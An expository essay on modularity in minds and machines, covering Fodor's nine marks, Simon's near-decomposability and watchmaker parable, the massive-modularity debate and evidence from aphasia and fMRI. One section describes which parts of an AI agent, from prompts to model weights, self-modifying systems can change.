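# Modularity in human and animal intelligence, and what it means for AI systems that modify their own parts

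## What counts as a module

A module is a part of a system that does a distinct job and depends less on the other parts than its own elements depend on each other. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into such parts. Engineers build cars, telephones and computer programs out of modules. Psychologists have long disputed whether minds and brains are also modular, and the same question now arises for artificial neural networks and for the programs that people build around them.

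Whether a part of a mind or machine counts as a module matters to anyone who wants to change it. A surgeon who removes brain tissue to stop seizures needs to know whether the patient will still be able to speak. An engineer who corrects one false fact in a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, needs to know whether the correction will make the model worse at arithmetic. A program that rewrites its own memory must also keep working with whatever it has written. If the parts are well separated, someone can improve and test one without touching the rest. Otherwise, a change to one part may affect any of the others, and only a test of the whole system will find those effects.

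Researchers have used the word "module" for several different properties, however, and a part may have one of them and lack another.

### Fodor's nine marks

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its technical use in psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) set out to revive faculty psychology, the view that mental life depends on many fundamentally different mechanisms. He called faculties that would serve thought about any subject, such as memory and attention, horizontal. A vertical faculty deals with only one subject, such as language. Fodor's modules are vertical faculties.

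He gave nine features that tend to occur together in a module. They follow in his order, with examples mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

1. Domain specificity. The system answers a narrow range of questions, for example about faces or about the grammar of a sentence.
2. Mandatory operation. It runs whether or not the person wants it to. Someone who knows English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
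3. Limited central accessibility. The intermediate steps are closed to consciousness. A listener is aware of what a sentence means and unaware of the analysis of sounds that came before.
4. Fast processing, which for Fodor means half a second or less. People who repeat speech while they are hearing it lag behind by about 250 milliseconds.
5. Informational encapsulation, which needs a fuller account below.
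6. Shallow outputs. The result is cheap to compute and fairly general: a visual system might deliver "dog" or "chair" but hardly "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture, meaning circuits that serve this system.
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns, such as the loss of face recognition in a person whose other abilities are normal.
9. A characteristic course of development. Children usually produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

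Fodor wrote that modularity comes in degrees and that by "modular" he always meant modular "to some interesting extent", so the list is not a definition. A system qualifies as a module if it has most of the listed features to an appreciable degree, and some features count more than others.

The most important feature of a module is informational encapsulation. A process is encapsulated if it cannot use most of what the rest of the mind knows. Fodor's example is the blink. If an old friend who would never hurt you jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink however much you trust him, because the reflex has no access to your beliefs about his character. The Müller-Lyer illusion is similar. Two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

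In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), his summary of the book, Fodor used such cases to place perception between reflexes and thought. Like thought, perception draws inferences. What a person sees contains more information than the light that reaches the eye, so the visual system must add something, and it needs some background knowledge to do so. But the illusion persists even when the viewer knows the true lengths, so the system evidently cannot use everything the viewer knows. Fodor concluded that a perceptual module resembles a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use only that database and the current input, and it lacks access to at least some information available elsewhere in the mind.

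Several of the other marks of a module follow from this one. A process that consults less information can finish sooner and with less computation, and a process without access to a person's wishes will run even when the person wishes it wouldn't. Fodor held that thinking is different, because almost anything a person knows may be relevant to a problem. A later school, the massive modularists, disagreed and argued that reasoning is modular too.

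Whether a system counts as encapsulated also depends on where one draws its boundary. In the McGurk effect, people hear one syllable while watching a face pronounce a different one, and they report hearing a third. If the module is hearing, visual information has entered it from outside, but if it is a speech module that takes in both sound and sight, the effect is compatible with encapsulation.

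Encapsulation limits what flows into a module, which protects the module when someone alters another part of the mind. It doesn't limit how the rest of the mind uses the module's output, so altering the module can still affect other parts. Even if vision were perfectly encapsulated, a change inside it would still reach every belief that depends on sight.

### Functional specialisation and near-decomposability

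Many psychologists use a looser standard. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) proposes defining a module by its function, as a mechanism that natural selection has shaped to process certain information for a certain task. The paper compares modules with bodily structures such as the skin, liver, eyes and aorta. Biologists can regard each of these as modular, although no checklist of abstract features covers them all. By the same reasoning, showing that a mental process is slow or open to outside influence does not show that it lacks a specialised job.

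Barrett and Kurzban also explained why two of Fodor's marks, domain specificity and encapsulation, are easy to confuse. If a module is like a pipe, domain specificity concerns what can enter at the mouth, and encapsulation concerns whether anything can get in through the walls. But real mechanisms may not resemble pipes, and once any influence on processing can count as an input, the two marks become hard to tell apart. Barrett had therefore suggested asking separately how much information a mechanism can reach and how much of it the mechanism can process. For example, a system that estimates how often events happen might be able to search widely through the mind but process only information in the form of frequencies.

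This definition excludes very little. Barrett and Kurzban accept that every brain system carries out specific tasks, so they prefer to ask what a system computes rather than whether it is a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their definition an extreme case among the permissive ones. We also cannot tell how far a fault in a part will spread just from knowing that the part has a specialised job.

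In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, looked at how strongly the parts of a system act on each other rather than at what they are for. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each subsystem. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run its behaviour depends only on their aggregate behaviour.

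Simon gives the example of a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. A matrix describes this process. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large if the cubicles share a partition, small if they share a wall between rooms, and zero if they share neither.

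A made-up case with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each shows the pattern. The cubicles have equal heat capacity, and the rates are per hour:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large numbers fall into two blocks, one for each room. With these rates, a temperature difference inside a room halves about every 21 minutes, and a difference between the rooms takes about 70 hours to halve. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Room B responds to the average warmth of room A and hardly at all to how that warmth was initially spread across A's cubicles, which is what Simon meant by dependence "in an aggregate way".

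How many modules such a system has depends on how small an interaction the observer ignores and how long the observer waits. A heater in room A seems to have no effect on room B after an hour, but the effect is plain a week later. Someone who changes one part and tests the others right away may therefore miss harm that appears later. Simon also noted an exception in one of his own examples. Most industries in an economy trade mainly with a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

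### Specialised, separable, replaceable

Anyone who wants to change one part of a system needs to distinguish three properties. A part is specialised if it contributes mainly to one kind of task. It is separable if someone can disable it with little effect on the other parts' tasks. It is replaceable if someone can substitute another part without redesigning or retraining the rest.

A dishwasher in a fitted kitchen illustrates two properties of a module. It is specialised because it only washes dishes, and separable because the oven and fridge keep working if it breaks down. A specialised machine is not always separable. If the dishwasher and freezer share a fuse, a short circuit in the dishwasher will cut power to the freezer and thaw the food, although each machine still has a single job.

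A part can be specialised and separable without being replaceable. Whether the owner can replace a dishwasher, for example, depends on the kitchen around it. If the gap under the worktop, the hose and the plug have standard sizes, almost any new machine will do. But suppose the builder cut the cabinets to fit an unusual model and ran the pipes to its connections. That machine is as specialised as any other, and the rest of the kitchen still works when it fails, but no other machine will fit unless somebody saws the cabinets and moves the pipes.

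The last two properties differ in general, because disabling a part shows whether the other parts can work without its output, while exchanging it shows whether they can work with a different output. The other parts may have developed around the peculiarities of the old one. Engineers deal with this through an interface, an agreement on what one part may send to another and rely on receiving from it. Standard plugs and hoses are an interface, but they can leave something out. A new dishwasher may fit them perfectly and still draw so much hot water that the shower runs cold. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part alters the behaviour of others, and here the dishwasher and shower are coupled through the boiler, which the interface doesn't cover.

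None of Fodor's nine marks concerns replacement, though domain specificity bears on specialisation and characteristic breakdown bears on separability. The philosopher Peter Carruthers came closer when he described complex biological systems as assemblies of "separately modifiable, functionally autonomous components". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward and Fiona Cowie object that the number of a person's lungs is not separately modifiable, because the genetic and developmental mechanisms that settle it depend on those that produce the body's left-right symmetry. Yet a patient can survive the removal of one lung, so a part that is hard to redesign separately may still be removable.

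Carruthers also argued that a module can change independently only if other systems cannot read its inner workings, because otherwise any change to those workings would also change the systems that read them. The encyclopedia's answer is that a monitor might work the same way regardless of the details of the process it monitors. This holds for a monitor that checks only whether a process has finished, for example, but is much less convincing for one that uses the details.

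### Dissociation, ablation and correlation

Researchers usually cannot see the boundaries of modules, so they infer them from behaviour. The classic evidence from patients is a dissociation, in which brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts. A patient who can still read but no longer recognises faces may have a general loss of capacity that affects face recognition first because it is harder. In a double dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse. This is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both patients.

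Even so, separate modules are only one possible explanation for a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examined the inference by training small networks on two tasks, damaging them and studying the dissociations that appeared. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, uncover the modules of the mind, but that a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of theories is unable to reproduce it. His example is a reading disorder in which patients can read familiar words but struggle with invented ones, which challenges some network models of reading. This seems the right way to use such cases, because they rule theories out more reliably than they prove that a particular module exists.

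Ablation is the deliberate version of the same method. The experimenter disables a chosen part and measures which abilities suffer. In an animal, this can mean destroying or silencing tissue. In a neural network, it can mean setting the output of some units to zero, and in a program, switching off a component and running the same tests again. Unlike with a stroke or an accident, the experimenter can choose where the damage occurs to test a hypothesis. Ablation measures separability, but only for the abilities the experimenter tests. Finding out whether a part is replaceable requires putting in a different part and leaving everything else unchanged.

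Researchers can also look for modules without studying brain damage, by measuring how test scores correlate. They give many people or animals the same set of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair. The coefficient runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means the scores have no linear relationship and 1 means they rise together in a perfect straight line. Human scores correlate positively across tests, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single statistic, the g factor. The correlations would be near zero if each test drew on a separate part and nothing linked the quality of those parts.

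A positive correlation does not by itself show that the tests share a part. Kitchens with good ovens probably tend to have good dishwashers too, because wealthier households buy both, but either machine can break without the other. Health or schooling could similarly raise many mental abilities at once. Correlations measure differences between individuals, while ablation tests how parts depend on each other within one individual, so the two methods can give different results for the same system without contradiction.

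### What an agent can change in itself

In current AI research, an agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, uses tools and acts on the results. The model is typically a large language model, and its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, store what it learned in training. Everything else in the agent is the harness. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) count tools, context, memory, skills and executable code as the harness's components in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of self-improving systems. The harness assembles the information for each call to the model, carries out the operations the model requests, and makes the results available for later decisions.

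Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own parts and then keeps using. An agent that tries a new wording once and throws it away has not modified itself. Zhou and colleagues represent the system in round *t* as a pair, the model *M* and the harness *H*. In each round of change, the system constructs a candidate version of itself, something assesses the candidate, and a rule determines what to keep for round *t* + 1. They call this recursive self-improvement when the revised system produces further revisions as well as doing its ordinary tasks. A modification need not be an improvement, since the assessment may be poor and the rule may keep a harmful change.

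The methods in their survey reach nearly every part of an agent:

| Part | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other context | Give the model its instructions, inputs and relevant history | New task instructions, or new rules for compressing a long history |
| Tools | Let the agent obtain information or act on its environment | A revised version of a tool's code |
| Memory | Keeps information for later retrieval | Strategies drawn from past successes and failures |
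| Skills | Package instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task | A corrected procedure after a comparison of good and bad runs |
| Control code | Coordinates model calls, tools and memory | An edit to the agent's own program |
| Other agents | Share the work, or propose changes to the first agent | A rewrite of the agent that proposes the changes |
| Model weights | Hold what the model has learned | Further training on material that the model itself wrote |

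In this scheme, any part that a round does not replace stays in use, so after a partial change, new parts have to work with old ones. If an agent reorganises its memory but the control code is still written for the old format, the agent will fail even if both are sound. Some methods avoid such mismatches by changing several parts together. Zhou and colleagues mention one that revises skills along with their executable tools, and another that permits coordinated changes to code, context, memory and skills while the model stays fixed. However, changing several parts at once makes it harder to tell which change affected performance.

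Programmers have split the harness into named files and functions, and have sometimes written down what each requires from the others. A model's weights have no such labeled divisions. Training adjusts very many of them together to improve the final output, without anyone assigning one group to grammar and another to arithmetic. Only experiments can show whether the result contains modules in any of these senses.

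## Theoretical arguments about modular minds

Several arguments about modular minds start from general facts about how complex things arise, or from what thinking requires, rather than from examining any particular brain. One of the best known comes from Herbert Simon's paper on near-decomposability.

### Simon's two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, and whenever he puts down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds subassemblies of about ten parts that hold together by themselves. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the piece he is working on, so his business prospers while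 Tempus loses his shop.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let *E*(*n*) be the average number of additions, including wasted ones, that it takes to finish an assembly of *n* parts. The watchmaker must first reach *n* − 1 parts and then add one more, and in 1% of cases that last addition fails and he begins again from nothing:

*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × *E*(*n*)

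Since *E*(0) is zero, the solution is *E*(*n*) = (1/0.99ⁿ − 1)/0.01. For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, so he needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each: a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each takes him about 10.6 additions, or about 1,170 in all, so Tempus does nearly 2,000 times as much work.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He reasoned that Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies, that Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), and that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The estimate is too high because Hora's loss of about five parts applies only to attempts interrupted by the phone. Roughly nine in ten of his attempts succeed and use all ten additions, so his average attempt takes about 9.6 additions, and Tempus's average attempt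 is only about ten times as long.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings, as the same formula shows:

| Chance of interruption per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 | about 1,970 |

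In a quiet workshop Hora is the slower of the two, because joining the subassemblies is extra work.

Simon meant the parable as a lesson about evolution. He pictured parts drifting into a small volume one at a time, with a fixed chance that they disperse before the next one arrives unless they have already formed something stable. Nobody needs to plan the result, because stable combinations last and can become building blocks for larger ones. Complex forms should therefore appear much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms. Simon argued that so many complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts because other kinds would not have had time to evolve. He warned against taking the number seriously because the assumptions are unrealistic, although he thought they probably understate the advantage.

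Another of his examples is about finding a solution rather than assembling one. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who must get all ten right at once faces 100¹⁰ combinations and will try about half of them, or fifty billion billion, before the safe opens. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time in about 500 tries. This works only if the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the others and the thief can hear each click. Without the clicks, he would learn only whether the whole combination was right, even if the dials were independent. The same two requirements matter for systems that try to improve themselves part by part.

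Hora's subassemblies are stable, but a hundredth of a watch may be a handful of gears with no use of its own. A watch made by Hora will probably stop if one gear breaks, just as one of Tempus's would. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect stable pieces during construction, but not to expect that the pieces will be specialised or that the finished product will survive the loss of one.

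### Fodor on perception and reasoning

Fodor defended his division between modular perception and non-modular reasoning by looking at the work that each has to do.

In Fodor's account, perception tracks what is happening here and now, such as whether food or a predator is nearby. An animal needs perception to be fast, even if that causes some false alarms, because a more careful answer could come too late. It also needs perception not to be swayed by what it hopes to see. Both needs favour encapsulation. Reflexes would be faster still, but they are not enough for vision, because the same object casts very different patterns of light on the eye at different distances and angles, and the visual system has to work out which object is there. Slower, better informed thinking can then correct perception's mistakes.

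Reasoning has to settle what to believe, and Fodor held that no encapsulated system could do this. One reason he gave is that belief is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows may bear on anything else. Someone who wonders whether a neighbour is at home may use the lit window, the day of the week or news of a rail strike, and nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. Belief is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well a belief is supported depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes. The lit window might mean a burglar, but the neighbour's return is a simpler explanation and disturbs fewer other beliefs.

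Fodor took both features from science, where even botany could in principle constrain astronomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real link between solar physics and evolutionary theory. The age of the sun, for example, limits how long life can have been evolving. If ordinary belief works like this, the system that forms beliefs needs access to potentially everything the person knows, and an encapsulated module lacks that access.

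Fodor concluded gloomily that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. He jokingly called this the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science". Scientists make progress when they can isolate a simple subsystem that behaves on its own much as it does within the whole system, which is possible with modules but not with global processes.

Critics have attacked the perceptual part of the theory with evidence that context affects what people hear. When a cough replaced the first sound of a word in "The *eel is on the axle", listeners filled the gap to make "wheel", or "peel" when the last word was "orange". Fodor had required that the information in such counterexamples come from outside the module, that it change perception itself and not a later judgement, and that the person be using the normal system, not a backup for poor signals. A defender can invoke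 the last condition here, since a cough might force a listener to guess. Other cases are weaker because they may reflect judgement rather than perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one, but the effect did not appear in a follow-up study in which participants were told to report only how far away the target looked.

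The argument about reasoning is harder to answer. Individual thinking may be less global than science, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument requires only that it be fairly global. Carruthers therefore weakened the requirement of encapsulation, so that a module can use some outside information but not all of it. Reasoning could consist of modules of this weaker kind, but that does not refute Fodor's conclusion about his own kind of module.

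### The case for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the hypothesis that the mind consists of modules throughout, including the parts that reason, plan and decide. Its defenders include Carruthers, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), Cosmides and Tooby proposed hundreds or thousands of modules, each for a problem that hunter-gatherers faced in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Proposed modules include ones for language, tool use, spatial relations and understanding other people's minds.

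Human ancestors had to solve the same problems again and again, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby argued that if specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have produced many of them. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices, much as one cook with a shelf of recipes can replace several cooks who each know one dish. The mind would then contain a great deal of specialised knowledge without a separate part for each subject.

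Another argument for modularity is that mental processes have limited time and energy. An exhaustive search through a person's beliefs would soon become impossible, because just 100 beliefs form 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ different sets. Carruthers inferred that every mental system must be closed to at least some outside information. But as Samuels also pointed out, a process with access to all information can still be feasible if it consults only some of it. And even if every system lacked access to some information, it would not follow that every system was a module.

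In his argument from design, Carruthers held that evolution can build complex organisms in small steps only if selection can improve one component without disturbing the rest. Woodward and Cowie objected that brain development seems to prevent some areas from changing size independently of others, so selection for one ability would also alter tissue that serves other abilities. *Evo Devo meets the mind* distinguishes developmental modules from functional and mental ones. The distinction matters because two abilities may be separate in the adult even though the same genes and growth processes shape both, in which case evolution could not easily adjust either one by itself.

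Carruthers's definition of a module also limits what the argument can show. *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* starts from the everyday sense of an isolable part with a function, and gives the example of a hi-fi system, whose tape deck is specialised, separable and replaceable. Yet Carruthers expects many mental modules to be clumsy combinations of older resources, as a penguin's flippers are converted wings, and he allows different modules to share parts. He notes that damage could still impair one module selectively by cutting its links to a shared part. But replacing the shared part would change every module that uses it. Evolved modules might therefore be separable in this limited way without being replaceable like a tape deck.

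Many of these modules would be systems for learning, so massive modularity does not imply rigid behaviour. A desert ant calculates the distance and direction of food from its nest, and can use the result to carry food home or to go back for more. Carruthers counts this as learning because the ant acquires new information, by a procedure suited to that one task. One argument for massive modularity, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia as reconstructed by Robert Wilson, is that such animals have massively modular minds and human minds extend theirs in small steps. Wilson objected that many small steps can together remove a feature, even if each step nearly preserves it. The evidence from ants and other animals is also mostly about specialised learning, which is not enough to establish modules even in Carruthers's sense.

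### Getting information to the right module

A mind made only of specialised parts has to get each piece of information to the part that can use it. Fodor called this the input problem. If a person sees someone take the last piece of cake, some mechanism must send that observation to a module for social exchange rather than one for tool use. That mechanism would have to handle every kind of information, so the mind would contain at least one general system.

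Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the definition of modules by function, answered by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme floats among many molecules and acts only on those that fit its shape. Perceptual systems could likewise put their results in a common workspace, where each specialised module could respond to whatever matches its own template without a central dispatcher.

This seems a good answer to Fodor's objection as he put it, but it makes all the modules depend on the workspace and on the form in which the perceptual systems write their results there. A change to that form could stop many modules from recognising their inputs, even if the modules themselves stayed the same. The comparison also leaves open what happens when an observation fits several templates, or none.

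Modular accounts of the mind must also explain how people combine information from different modules. People can think about the price of a tool and the honesty of its seller in a single thought, which seems to require a mechanism that handles both subjects. Carruthers proposed that this mechanism is language. In his account, the language system is itself a module, but it can join the outputs of other modules in one sentence, which the person can then use in further thinking. Philosophers dispute whether language can do this. If it does, it has strong links to nearly everything else in the mind, as consumption does in Simon's economy.

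Carruthers also showed how a module might accept information on any subject and still do a narrow job. He described a simple module for practical reasoning, which works as follows:

1. It takes the animal's strongest current desire, *P*.
2. It searches for a belief of the form "if *Q*, then *P*".
3. It checks whether the animal can bring about *Q* here and now. If so, the animal does it.
4. If not, it searches for a belief of the form "if *R*, then *Q*", and continues backwards in this way.
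5. After a fixed number of steps without success, it moves on to the next strongest desire.

The beliefs can be about anything, but the module can do very little with them. It cannot even combine two beliefs with "and". Carruthers thought a real system of this kind would count as a module, because it could have a distinct function and its computations should be feasible. He conceded that human practical reasoning is nothing like this. People use all kinds of logical relations and mix subjects freely when they decide what to do.

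### Solving new problems

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) object to massive modularity mainly because natural selection can shape a specialised mechanism only for problems that recur, yet people solve new problems all the time. A module turns a characteristic kind of input into a characteristic kind of output, and a new problem has no past cases from which such a rule could have evolved.

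Cosmides and Tooby dismissed general mechanisms as achieving generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude". Chiappe and MacDonald replied that ancestral environments rewarded generality. Pollen from Europe shows repeated shifts between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and some climatic changes took only decades. The largest increases in the brain size of human ancestors coincided with the largest swings in climate. This timing fits their account, but it is weak evidence about which mechanisms the larger brains contained.

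Evolutionary psychologists have a strong argument, which Chiappe and MacDonald accept, that a purely general problem solver would not know which problems to solve. It would have countless possible actions at every moment and no standard for judging what was relevant or when it had succeeded. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that evolution supplied motives without fixing the means of satisfying them. A hungry child has a goal and can tell when it has reached it, but may get there by crying for a parent, by copying someone else, by accident or by making a plan. This answer is partial because hunger gives the child a goal and brings to mind what worked before, but does not identify which of the child's beliefs would help with a jar it has never seen.

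They therefore take a middle position. They accept that modules are the best solution for stable features of the environment, such as the three-dimensional structure of space, and they think that general mechanisms work with information the modules provide.

In one of their examples, the two sides could be giving different names to the same mechanism. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens got it by pulling up a length of string with the beak, holding it with a foot and pulling again. The separate movements may be innate, but the sequence was new, and Heinrich thought the birds had planned it. Carruthers's simple module could in principle produce such a plan by working back from the meat to the string and from the string to the foot. But it could do the same for any other goal, so Chiappe and MacDonald could fairly call it a general mechanism.

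### Whether the two sides disagree

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the entire debate over massive modularity rests on a confusion of this kind. They distinguish two levels of describing a mind. At the functional level, the mind is a collection of mechanisms, and a module is any mechanism with a specialised job. At the intentional level, the mind is an agent with beliefs and wishes, and a module is a part that operates outside that agent's influence. Encapsulation applies only at the intentional level, because it means independence from a central agent, and the functional level has no such agent. A mechanism for detecting cheats could therefore be a module in the functional sense and still use everything the person knows. Evolutionary psychologists who call it a module and followers of Fodor who deny this could both be right.

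According to Pietraszewski and Wertz, critics of evolutionary psychology complain that the functional sense of "module" is banal because it applies to everything, and that evolutionary psychologists adopted it only after the stronger claim became hard to defend. Cowie and Woodward hold that no single meaning of "module" both matches how evolutionary psychologists use the word and makes their central claim true.

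Egeland's *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024) defends the debate as a real disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that most supporters of massive modularity expect a module to be domain specific as well as to have a specialised job. Some of their opponents also care more about domain specificity than about encapsulation. These supporters and opponents therefore disagree about how much of the mind consists of mechanisms that deal with only one subject. Chiappe and MacDonald's objection about new problems belongs to that question. Pietraszewski and Wertz are probably right about exchanges in which one side means function and the other encapsulation, but their diagnosis does not account for the whole dispute.

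### From advantages to actual brains

The arguments for modularity show why evolution would favour it under certain conditions. Hora's method helps if interruptions are common, and specialised solvers help if the same problems keep coming back. Neither condition guarantees that evolution produced a modular design, because evolution had to start from existing brains, and shared growth processes may have ruled out some changes. Researchers have since used simulated networks to test which pressures produce modules.

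Fodor's argument has a similar limit. It describes what a system needs access to in order to form beliefs well, but people may form their beliefs with much less. Someone may glance at the window and decide that the neighbour is at home without ever considering the rail strike.

The fact that a module would have been useful to our ancestors does not show that humans have it. Some evolutionary psychologists have proposed that humans have a separate mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, which would have been useful to any ancestor who traded favours. If it were separable, some people should lose it and keep the rest of their social understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, deficits in reasoning about social exchange occur together with other social impairments.

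## Brain injury and brain imaging in humans

Neurologists have found other abilities that people can lose separately. Some brain injuries leave people unable to recognise familiar faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. According to Halgren (1999), the damage usually includes the posterior fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. A few patients have the reverse problem and recognise faces but not everyday objects.

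Language is a harder test of modularity, because so many other mental abilities might depend on it. Carruthers, for example, thinks that people use language to combine information from different modules. If he is right, a person who loses grammar should also lose some kinds of thought.

### Arithmetic without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language, caused by extensive injuries to the left side of the brain at least three years earlier. The men still understood many single words but could not use grammar. In one test they heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. None of them did better than chance.

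Arithmetic also depends on order, since 59 − 13 is not the same as 13 − 59. The researchers therefore gave the men subtractions and divisions with the larger number sometimes first and sometimes second, along with other problems:

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (out of 100, guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences (out of 100, guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
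| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in both orders (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Arithmetic problems with brackets resemble sentences with one clause inside another. A person who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The three men made this kind of mistake only 7 times in 192 problems, so most of their errors had other causes.

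Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Language and mathematics may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, at least in adults. Or both may use the same mechanism, specialised for neither, and the men's injuries may have cut language off from it while arithmetic still had access. The test scores fit both explanations equally well.

The result also depended on the researchers writing all the arithmetic problems in digits. S.O., a former university professor with advanced training in mathematics, labeled quantities up to 20 correctly every time with digits, but only 14% of the time with written number words. A test that used number words would have made him look as if he had lost his arithmetic too.

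Other people with aphasia do much worse with numbers. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, some participants were good at counting and at converting numbers between formats, but two with Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speech production and grammar, had severe difficulty. These cases are consistent with the three men's results, because injuries are often large enough to damage neighbouring systems together. A few clear cases are enough to show that adults can do arithmetic without grammar. The men's results don't show that a child could learn arithmetic without language, since all three had learned it long before their injuries.

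Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier tested reasoning about other minds in a patient who had lost grammar. They showed the patient a familiar container with something unexpected inside. The patient understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents, which requires distinguishing another person's false belief from one's own knowledge.

### How a localiser scan works

Brain injuries rarely affect only the area a researcher wants to study, so much of the evidence for specialised regions comes from scanning healthy people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each.

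A region with a particular job may lie in a slightly different place in each person. If researchers average the same coordinates across many brains, they may mix one person's face region with another person's object region. A localiser scan avoids this by finding the region in each person separately:

1. The person watches blocks of pictures of two kinds. In *Dissociated modulations of multivoxel activation patterns in the ventral and dorsal visual pathways*, for example, each of two runs contained five blocks of faces and five of tools, with rests in between. Each block had 16 pictures, one per second, and the person reported whether each picture was new, to make sure they paid attention.
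2. For each voxel, the researchers compare the response to faces with the response to tools.
3. They mark the voxels in the expected part of the brain that respond reliably more to faces.
4. They scan the person again with new material and measure the response of the marked voxels.

After researchers pick the voxels that seem to prefer faces, they need new data to measure that preference. The signal is noisy, so some of the voxels they picked will have seemed to prefer faces only by chance. If they measured the preference in the same data, they would find one even in a brain with no face region. Researchers call this mistake double dipping.

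Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, used this method to look for a region specialised for faces. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus that responded significantly more to faces than to common objects. They then ran further tests of this preference within each person's own area. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, attributes the paper's influence more to its method, and the picture of the mind that followed from it, than to its particular findings. Researchers went on to find many other specialised regions.

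A scan of this kind shows that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. The angular gyrus, towards the back of the left hemisphere, often becomes active when people multiply. Yet two of the men with aphasia solved 19 and 17 of 20 multiplication problems despite extensive damage there, while S.O., whose angular gyrus was intact, solved only 13.

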